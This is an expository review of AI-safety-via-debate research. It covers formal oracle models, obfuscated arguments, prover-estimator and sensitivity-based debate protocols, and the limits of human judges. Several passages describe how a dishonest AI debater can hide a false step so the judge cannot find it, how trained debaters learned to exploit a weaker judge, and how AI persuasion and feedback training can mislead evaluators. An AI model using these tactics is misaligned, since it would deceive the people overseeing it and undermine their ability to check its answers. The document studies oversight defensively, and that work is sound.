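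Opposing arguments may also help. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, a language model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they first read its arguments for both answers. In the extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both sides improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached the wrong one. Participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy does better than the model alone if the model lacks some of the person's knowledge, but the advantage shrinks as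 models learn more.

### Judges who start with a false belief

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommended testing debate on questions where judges have strong and inaccurate beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a related test with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, so the beliefs were weaker than those the 2023 paper recommended testing. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

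Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate can correct some systematic errors, then, and the oracle model can't represent that correction if the judge's answer is fixed in advance. But 57.6% is a modest result, because guessing would be right half the time, and over 40% of the judges were still wrong after hearing the truth from one side. Confidence helped identify the better answers. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

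The results for groups fit the rule that a majority vote of independent judges improves on a single judge only if each is right more than half the time. Before the debate, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time, so polling more people didn't overcome their mistaken beliefs. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other had no measurable benefit.

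Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, which let them control the judges' beliefs directly. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they gave some copies a true belief and others a false one. After a debate, copies in the minority with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while copies with the false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and the respective rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. These results matter for any protocol that, like UK AISI's, replaces the human judge with a simulation.

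None of these error rates comes from the induced distribution. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater its statement, and the debaters had not trained against the judges. They acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the claims an adversary would choose. They also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against a judge that was a weaker language model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

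## Questions the AI can answer and the human cannot

In the models so far, the debaters and the verifier all consult the same oracle, O. Irving pointed out that a shared oracle can't represent what an AI system can judge immediately, or the limits of its judgement.

Suppose an AI system has read a million court rulings and can tell immediately whether a court would enforce a given clause. A lawyer can't tell from reading the clause, but she could find out by going through 1,000 past cases and deciding for each one whether the court upheld a similar clause. The protocols with one oracle can handle this question only if the debaters work through all 1,000 of her decisions.

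### Two oracles

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which Brown-Cohen and Irving published in 2024, adds a second oracle, D, for the AI system's learned judgement. Both oracles can now answer a question z with yes, no or "I don't know", written ⊥. The model makes three assumptions about them:

- D knows the answer to every question that O can answer.
- D also knows the answers to some questions on which O returns ⊥, such as whether a court would enforce the clause.
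- A plan that consults only O can reproduce D's answer to z in about c(|z|) steps, where |z| is the length of the question.

The function c is the number of steps into which one AI judgement must be broken so that a person can judge each step. For the clause, c is about 1,000.

By the extended Church–Turing argument, a version of the AI's computation in human-sized steps should be at most polynomially longer, but even a modest polynomial can make it too long to use. If an AI system reaches an answer in a million steps and the human-sized version takes the square of that, it has 10¹² steps. An honest debater spending a thousandth of a second on each step would need about 32 years. The 2024 post describes a hypothetical case in which the human-sized version is about as long as a language model's entire training data, which the model has condensed into a quick rule of thumb. A protocol whose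 honest debaters must spell out every step is useless for such a question, even if the judge has to answer only one query.

### Breaking down only what is in dispute

Recursive debate tries to avoid this cost by breaking down only the judgements that the debaters dispute. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, and the plan asks D whether a court would enforce each of them. The debate then has five steps:

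1. A writes down a verdict for every clause.
2. B challenges one verdict, say the one on clause 412.
3. A writes down the 1,000 answers about past cases that support this verdict.
4. B challenges one of those answers, say the one about case 87.
5. The verifier asks the lawyer about case 87, and her answer decides the debate.

A writes 2,000 answers instead of a million, and the lawyer answers one question. The reduction grows with the number of levels. With k levels of t steps each, A writes about kt answers, while a full breakdown has tᵏ. For five levels of 1,000 steps, A writes about 5,000 answers instead of 10¹⁵.

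All of this depends on B knowing which verdict to challenge. With one oracle, an honest B can run the plan itself and compare its verdicts with A's. With two oracles, D also returns ⊥ on some questions. A can write "enforceable" next to 1,000 clauses of a new kind that neither debater can assess. If exactly one verdict is wrong, B has one chance in 1,000 of picking it. To be sure of finding it, B would have to make A break down every verdict, and the debate would again take a million steps.

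### Errors that neither debater can find

B may know that A's conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong. For example, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. The calculation proves this without revealing that 91 is 7 × 13. Computers can run similar tests on numbers with hundreds of digits, but no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers.

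In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used this difference to illustrate what they called an obfuscated argument. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose A claims that this number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so A divides that range into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

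Both debaters can run a primality test, so they know that one of the 1,000 claims is false, but they don't know which one, because finding out would help to factor x. B has to guess. A then divides the chosen interval in the same way, and B guesses again. After about a hundred rounds, each interval contains a single number, and the verifier could expose a false claim with one division. But B reaches the false claim only if it has guessed correctly in every round.

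Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard. They were more concerned about their experiments with human debaters. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

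The method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false answer F, A picks a statement P that has an even chance of being true and that nobody can settle. A then claims both "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if P is true and the first if it isn't, but nobody can tell which. A can defend each claim the same way, which gives four claims with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 99.9% chance of being true. In ordinary language, A chooses statements that sound like steps in an honest argument.

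The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because honest arguments can be long too. In two honest arguments from the physics experiments, Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of the steps and already had around 30. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can make the same objection to such an argument that an honest one makes to the intervals, which is that there is a mistake somewhere but it can't tell where. When the judge checks a single step, she finds it correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too.

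Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal a flaw. This holds if the argument is short, or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They had hoped that debate would reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. For debaters limited to polynomial time, they now thought the limit was MA, the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a randomized verifier can check.

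### Trapdoor questions

One idea in the 2024 post is to let B show that A is bluffing. In the factoring example, B can multiply two primes it chose and ask a copy of A that hasn't seen the debate whether some interval contains a factor of the product. If the copy says no and one of B's primes is in that interval, B can prove the answer false. Brown-Cohen and Irving call this a trapdoor query, because B secretly knows the solution to a problem that would otherwise be too hard for it.

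B must be able to produce such questions, and A must be unable to tell them from real ones. B can't always produce them. Suppose A makes claims about whether a text x has a partner w such that hashing the two together gives a code of all zeros. To plant a solution, B would have to find such a pair, which is infeasible with a good hash function. If the question also specifies the target code, B can choose x and w, hash them and use the result as the target.

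A commenter on the post asked why A's copy couldn't answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, B must then return to picking one of A's original claims, so B gains nothing. The reply was that a refusal would count against A only if the judge had reason to believe that the planted questions were as hard as the ones in the debate. The researchers didn't know how to express that assumption in a useful form and moved on to another protocol.

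### Estimating instead of searching

In that protocol, which *Prover-Estimator Debate* presented in June 2025, B no longer has to find the error. A, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. A then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must say whether B's probability for it is too high or too low.

In the factoring example, B knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false, so it gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. Suppose A says that this is too low for interval 412, and the truth is then revealed. If the interval contains no factor, A gains 0.001. If it contains one, A loses 0.999. The first outcome is 999 times as likely as the second, so A's average gain is zero. It is also zero if A says that the probability is too high. To gain on average, A would have to know more than B about where the factor is.

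The full game has d levels, with q subclaims at each step. A number ρ, fixed in advance, limits how sensitive A's arguments may be to errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give these rules:

1. A answers the original question with yes or no, and B states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The verifier draws a yes or a no with that probability. A earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer.
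2. At each level k, from d down to 1, A says whether B's latest probability is too high, about right or too low. A also breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
3. B states a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The verifier draws one combination and works out whether it would make the current claim true (1) or false (0).
4. If A said "too low", it earns this 1 or 0 minus B's earlier probability, divided by ρᵏ. If A said "too high", it earns the same amount with the opposite sign, and "about right" earns nothing.
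5. A chooses one subclaim, and B's probability for it carries over to the next level.
6. At the bottom, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw, and the reward is no longer divided.

B loses whatever A earns. The rewards grow from level to level, so if B lies early, it loses more when the lie is exposed than it gained by lying.

Suppose three studies all found a benefit from caffeine, and A truthfully claims that most of them did. The judge can confirm the result of any one study. There is one level, and ρ is 1.5. The table shows A's average earnings when A always reports the direction of B's error correctly.

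| B's strategy | Opening reward | Reward at level 1 | Reward from the judge's answer | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Gives the claim 40%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Gives the claim 40% and each study 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

In the second row, B contradicts itself at level 1, because three sound studies make the claim certain. In the third row, B avoids the contradiction by saying that there is a 60% chance that two of the three studies found no benefit, with every pair equally likely. Each study then has a 60% chance of having found a benefit. This is the least B can doubt the individual studies while staying consistent with its opening estimate. The judge's answer still exposes that doubt, and B's loss is smallest when it tells the truth.

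### Stable and unstable arguments

B can doubt a conclusion while having only small doubts about each subclaim, and how small those doubts can be depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε above 0, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The table gives the smallest ρ for four steps.

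| Claim | Correct answers | Errors needed to change the conclusion | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 3 studies found a benefit | 3 yes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Most of 99 studies found a benefit | 66 yes | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 studies found a benefit | 50 yes | 1 | 50 |
| All 2,000 passages of a contract are safe | 2,000 yes | 1 | 2,000 |

In the second row, the worst case for A is that a random 17 of the 66 favourable answers are wrong every time. Each answer then has only a 26% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The conclusion is therefore about 3.9 times (1/0.26) as likely to be wrong as any single answer.

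The contract shows how an unstable argument fails. All 2,000 passages are safe, and an honest A says so. A dishonest B says that the contract has no chance of being safe because exactly one passage is dangerous, and that each passage is equally likely to be the dangerous one. B's estimates are consistent. A can show that any passage is safe, but B already gave that passage a 99.95% chance of being safe, so A earns only 0.0005. With ρ = 4 and one level, A would have earned 0.0625 if B had told the truth, so B gains by lying. Raising ρ to 2,000 removes B's incentive to lie, but it also reduces an honest A's guaranteed reward to 1/4,000,000.

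Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this failure because the protocol cannot distinguish the honest A with its safe contract from a dishonest A with 1,000 intervals. B's estimates defeat both, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The definition of stability doesn't require independent evidence. An earlier preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected version uses each answer's overall probability of error and allows the errors to be correlated in any way. The majority of 66 studies therefore still has a ρ of 3.9 even if the studies contain the same mistakes.

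Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems might divide into exact ones, such as mathematical proofs, and ones that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science. Debaters could then prove the exact claims in a language such as Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A contract fits neither kind well. The argument that it is safe is as fragile as a mathematical proof, but a computer can't check whether a clause is dangerous.

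### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a plan can check with the judge's help. It has two parts:

- Completeness: suppose that, on a fraction 1 − γ of questions, some A can answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and that its arguments are also ρ-stable on a fraction 1 − γ. Then there is an A that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever B does.
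- Soundness: for every A, there is a B that limits A's average earnings to its share of correct answers, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small number η.

With ρ = 1.5 and one level, an A that is right about everything earns at least 0.44, while one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.36 plus η against a well-chosen B. Training therefore rewards A for being right, as long as B keeps responding well as A changes. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which A commits to a strategy and B responds to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise training B several times for each update to A.

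B needs more computation than A, but by the theorem a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can call A at every gate is enough, where n is the length of the input. The factor 2^(3q) arises because B has to give a probability for every combination of q answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant and note that when ρ is much smaller than q, the whole debate can take much less computation than a full breakdown, which has up to q^d parts.

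These bounds make the saving hard to achieve. The difference between a truthful A and a lying one is at most 1/ρ^(d+1), so η must be smaller than that and 1/η² larger than ρ^(2d+2). As d grows, the debate improves on a full breakdown only if ρ² is less than q. For arguments with ρ = 4, each step then needs at least 17 subclaims, which makes 2^(3q) more than two quadrillion.

A trained network might need far less computation than this, since the figure is only an upper bound from a proof. But the proof doesn't show how to obtain B in practice, because it constructs B by repeatedly correcting errors that A could exploit, and each correction requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training still has to find it. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had reported the problem of obfuscated arguments, praised the formal work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator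 Debate*, but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive oversight.

### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

The 2026 paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A breaks the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If B shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, A loses. Otherwise, B picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on it. After d levels, the judge settles the last subclaim.

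Suppose A argues that most of 99 studies support a claim, and says that 66 of them do. If most of them don't, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be lies. B can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the studies, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a lie. If A says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie may be enough to create a false majority, and B's chance could be as low as 2%. B can then object that the argument is too sensitive.

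The paper measures this with fractional block sensitivity. B gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, such that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the subclaims can have under this rule. For the 66 studies, B gives each a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. This equals the smallest ρ in the stability table because the two definitions are equivalent.

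The weights also determine how often B should pick each subclaim. Suppose A argues that a medicine is worth prescribing because it is safe and most trials found that it works. A says that all nine trials did. One lie about safety would change the conclusion, but it would take five lies about the trials to do so. B gives safety a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/5, for a total of 2.8, so it picks safety about 36% of the time and each trial about 7% of the time. B's chance of picking a lie is then about 36% whether A lied about safety or about five trials. If B picked all ten subclaims equally often, it would notice a lie about safety only 10% of the time. Single-prover protocols for robust plans choose the answers to check uniformly, so they can't concentrate on the important ones.

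At each level, B has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the lie, so a debate with d levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64 for a single debate, and running 293 debates raises it to at least 99%. If every step has 99 subclaims, the full breakdown has 970,299 questions at the bottom.

An honest A always wins if it can answer all the subclaims it raises and its arguments stay within the sensitivity limit. The intervals in the factoring example have a sensitivity of 1,000, so A loses as soon as B objects. The honest A with 2,000 safe passages loses in the same way.

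| | Prover-estimator debate | *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* |
|---|---|---|
| What B has to do | Estimate probabilities that A can't exploit | Calculate the weights and pick a subclaim at random |
| Where false claims fail | On average over many questions | On every individual question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | When A commits first and B adapts to it | Whatever the other debater does |
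| What a true, stable claim earns A | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average | A certain win |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* emphasises the improvements in the second and third rows. Its B follows the same procedure against every opponent, so training should be more stable than with a B that has to adapt to each new version of A.

Each debate ends with a question to the judge, so 293 debates require 293 answers. With ten levels instead of three, 99% reliability would require about 4.8 million answers. Under the 2023 protocols, the judge would answer only one question, but both debaters would have to work through the full breakdown, which recursion was meant to avoid.

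### Why no protocol can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that its protocol is instance-optimal. The lower bound it proves applies to each problem separately, not just to the hardest problems in a class. If every step of A's argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, any method of checking that argument needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that is 63 queries, compared with the 293 debates above.

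The proof resembles the case of the two lawyers who disagree only about passage 1,203. If a checker makes few queries, reversing some set of answers that it rarely examines would change the conclusion. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, because otherwise one query could settle many of them.

The lower bound is consistent with the protocols that ask the judge a single question, because it treats B and the verifier as one checker and so also counts the queries B makes when it predicts the judge's answers. In the 2023 protocols, B may make one such query for every step of the plan.

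The bound applies only if the checker has no way to learn about the judge's answers except by querying O. If B has an intuition like D, it might guess better than chance where A is lying, even if it couldn't prove it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* leaves open whether a protocol could use B's ability to solve the same problems as A.

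## What the oracle leaves out of human reasoning

The debate theorems hold even for a lawyer who is biased or answers two wordings of the same question differently, because each wording counts as a separate question. They don't apply when her answer depends on something outside the text, such as what she read a minute earlier or who has been talking to her.

### Context and order

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested how well people judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, backed by short quotations. In one case, the expert falsely claimed that a film featured a group of high-school activists, quoting the review's descriptions of them as "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, at least one of them a college graduate, but the judges saw only the quotations. Ought describes such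 claims as more than 60% likely given the quotation alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

The oracle model can account for this by treating the claim with a quotation and the claim with the whole review as two different questions, and a plan can use the second. That lengthens the question from about 200 characters (1,600 bits) to about 5,000 (40,000 bits). In the 2023 protocol with cross-examination, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the question, so it rises 25-fold, which hardly matters for a computer. But the judge has to read for several minutes instead of a few seconds, and this still counts as one query in the theory.

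Order effects are harder to handle. Suppose a lawyer's verdict on a clause depends on the order in which she read nine others. There are 362,880 possible orders, and each is a separate query that can have a different answer. The plan has to prescribe one order, so the "correct" result depends on a choice that may be impossible to justify. The plan could instead have many lawyers judge the clause, each after reading the other nine in a random order, but that would require the protocol for random answers, which uses far more human work.

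Debaters can also manipulate the context a judge sees. In the caffeine plan, the question about study 57 consists of a fixed instruction and the text of the study, so debater B can choose which study the judge reads but not how it is presented. But when debater A writes the research plan or the subclaims itself, it can surround a bad step with true background that makes the step look good. One remedy is to let the opponent add context too, as Ought did by having a second expert pick opposing quotations. False claims still got through, partly because the facts that would have corrected the judges were scattered across the review and no short quotation contained them.

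### Persuasion

Unlike an oracle, people can be persuaded, and AI systems have become very good at persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

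The table shows how far the human persuaders moved participants, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
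| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. They gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to an AI system than after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

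The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to debate. The topics had no answer key, so the experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not how often they ended up wrong. Each participant also faced a single persuader, and two equally skilled opponents might cancel each other out. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which puts an honest debater at a disadvantage because it has to find true claims while a liar can invent them. The share of false claims also had almost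 no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

The 2023 protocols protect the judge here because she never talks to the debaters. She sees one disputed step, and in the caffeine study neither debater wrote it. The result for the slowed-down AI systems suggests that short questions in a fixed format are the right defence, but supplying missing context makes the questions longer.

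A theorist could also put the debaters' arguments into the query, so that the judge's answer is a function of the question and everything she has read about it. The theorems then apply again, but the correct result becomes whatever she would conclude after reading those arguments, and an AI system that persuades her of something false has broken no rule. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* counts supervision as effective if it creates the same incentives as unlimited human judgement would. If the humans are persuadable, unlimited judgement rewards persuasion. This already happens in ordinary training. A speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on testing debate in practice, says it is well documented that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading their evaluators.

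### Second thoughts

Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The same people therefore gave different answers before the conversation, just after it and months later.

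If a person's answers change over time, an oracle that models them needs the date in the query, and an oversight plan needs a rule for which date counts. The latest answer may not be the most considered one, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and asking again doesn't show whether an answer changed through forgetting or reflection.

Another option is to define the oracle's answer as what the judge would say after thinking it over, perhaps after a day with the documents. The proofs don't change, but a one-minute query becomes a day's work, and the debaters must predict considered opinions, which are probably rarer in their training data than quick ones. More time also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the confirmation-bias study, the freelancers who researched questions for 20 minutes did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

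People also learn on the job. An expert who has examined fifty trials for flaws will probably examine the next one better, but an oracle has no memory. The plan could include her earlier cases in each question, which would make each question longer than the last, or it could use a new judge every time and lose the benefit of experience.

Some researchers have a different reason for wanting the judge to learn. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on human-moderated debate between AI systems, describes the hope that for every answer people rely on, a human will, in some context, have fully understood why it is correct. The oracle protocols aren't designed to ensure this. At the end of the caffeine debate, the judge knows something about study 57 and the researcher knows the conclusion, but possibly nobody understands why it is right.

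### One step at a time

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do complex thinking by dividing it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who sees little of the rest. A protocol that shows the judge only one disputed step depends on this idea, which Ought's film-review experiment tested directly.

The main analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. For each claim, the expert built a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Each participant judged a single step, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim, or whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. A debate would work the same way if B knew the judge well, because B would pick the step she was most likely to reject.

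Participants who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With two-level trees, the best rule for combining judgements accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. Ought chose the rule after seeing the data, so 69% probably overstates its accuracy.

The low acceptance rate for true claims would fall further in longer arguments. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps pass independently, a sound step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with 20 steps would survive only about 1.5% of the time against an opponent who can find the failing step.

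The judges' mistakes had recognisable causes. One reviewer valued a film's artistic take on history and was glad the film was spreading despite a ban in China. The false claim was that the reviewer was glad to see its political statement spread. All the subclaims looked relevant, and the judges didn't notice that none of them supported the point about its political statement. The opposing expert couldn't explain the gap because the rules allowed only quotations. Judges also tended to reject true claims when the evidence was indirect. In another review, a long paragraph described the small humiliations of the heroine's daily life. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, so a judge who saw only one could not have known that the paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable.

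A defender of factored cognition can reply that a person who reads the whole review also thinks in small steps, so the right steps exist and these trees were too small to contain them. Ought expected bigger trees to help, as well as rebuttals that explain instead of just quoting, but it had not tried either. Its data also couldn't show whether two levels were better than one. The experiment is therefore evidence against little more than very small trees with clumsy rebuttals.

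### Judges who differ

The basic theory assumes one judge who answers every question with the same effort. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* objects that oversight protocols assume a single person who can give a clear and correct judgement on every subtask. It argues that experts would disagree on some subtasks, such as judging how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is covertly pursuing its own aims. Dividing up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often that is true in alignment research.

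The model can easily account for questions that take different amounts of work to judge. Suppose 190 of the 200 caffeine studies take an expert ten minutes each to check and the other ten take a 40-hour week each. If every dispute concerns a hard study, 100 debates with one question each take 4,000 hours, compared with about 220 hours at the average of 2.2 hours per study. A theorist can count the judge's total time instead of the number of queries, and the 2023 theorem then limits the judge's time in a debate to the time needed for the slowest question in the plan. If a company can't spare 40 hours and tells its judges to stop after one, A can lie about the hard studies because the judges won't finish checking them.

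A single oracle can also easily represent several judges. For 500 lawyers, the plan adds nine bits to each question to indicate which lawyer should answer. Every theorem about arbitrary oracles still applies, but the difficulty is now in the plan, which must combine the lawyers' verdicts.

The rule for combining people's judgments can change the result. In Ought's experiment, at least four people judged each step, and their estimates varied widely. For the same answers, accuracy was 67% when using the most sceptical judge's estimate and requiring at least 29% confidence, but 55% when using the median judge's estimate and requiring 75%.

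Differences in values cause a further problem, which more data won't solve. Suppose three judges rank three essays as follows.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A plan that keeps the winner of each comparison will then choose C if it compares A and B first, and A if it compares B and C first. Debate will correctly establish whichever result the plan produces. Someone has to decide beforehand whose preferences count and in what order to compare the options, because no protocol can settle those questions.

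*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: contested values, limited attention, limited expertise, context-sensitive judgement and limited counterfactual reasoning. The last matters for any plan that asks a judge what she would have done in circumstances she has never faced, such as whether she would have designed the caffeine study differently.

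### Evidence that fails together

A plan combines the judge's answers by a fixed rule. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that nobody knows the right rule for the assessments that matter most. Its example is ten research papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Together the papers make scheming very unlikely if they are independent, but they could all be wrong at once if they rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

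Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that the system is dangerous only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in ten million. Now suppose the papers share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every paper is wrong; otherwise, each is wrong independently with probability one in nine. Each paper still has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the chance that all ten are wrong is now 10%, about a million times higher.

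A debate would not catch this. The judge can assess any one of the papers perfectly and answer "20%". If the plan is to multiply the ten numbers, debater A multiplies them correctly and debater B has no false step to point to, so the debate confirms the result even though the plan is bad.

The natural fix is to add questions about dependence. Asking about every pair is manageable, since ten papers form 45 pairs, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are. Suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them are independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if the three were independent. Asking about every group of two or more would take 1,013 questions for ten papers and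 about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

An opponent could reduce this work by naming the shared assumption and the papers that depend on it, for the judge to confirm. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* raises the question of whether oversight protocols could settle questions about independence in this recursive way. This would work for dependence that the opponent knows about. But a shared mistake that neither debater has noticed is as hard to point to as the false interval in an obfuscated argument.

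A plan can also assume the worst-case correlation between the papers' errors. Even then, the chance that all ten are wrong can't exceed the chance that any particular one is, so it is at most 20%. The corrected stability condition for prover-estimator debate is based on the same kind of reasoning, since it allows errors to be correlated in any way. The 20% bound is safe, but the other nine papers don't lower it.

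*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers some compromises. An agent could pick out a few key papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Or it could write a small number of new studies that capture the findings of the whole collection, and researchers could score them by how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer dependencies to check. The agent might still carry a shared assumption into the new studies, where it would be just as wrong, though perhaps easier to notice.

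Plans that multiply probabilities without a reason to treat them as independent fail when the evidence is correlated. The theorems still hold and some other plans still work, but for large bodies of AI-generated research there may be no better plan than multiplying in this way.

### Asking the judge for reasons

The complaints so far are that the oracle model simplifies people too much, but it can also be criticized for hiding their reasoning. An oracle returns only an answer, whereas a lawyer can explain her verdict and anyone can question her about the explanation.

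Longer answers alone don't change the theory. An oracle that returns an explanation of 1,000 characters is equivalent to one that answers 8,000 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit, so the results against single provers still apply. An explanation gives the verifier new power only if it answers questions that nobody has asked.

Suppose the lawyer says that she rejects any clause that lets the supplier leave without notice, and accepts everything else. If that is exactly true, a program can check all 2,000 passages of the contract and the oracle is no longer needed. If the rule matches her verdicts on 99.9% of passages, it will be wrong about two passages in the contract on average, and one error may be enough to ruin the client. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that people can have correct intuitions about values without being able to state precise rules behind them, which is a reason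 to expect such exceptions. A rule with a few exceptions is good enough for a plan that tolerates a few wrong answers, but single-prover protocols already work for those plans.

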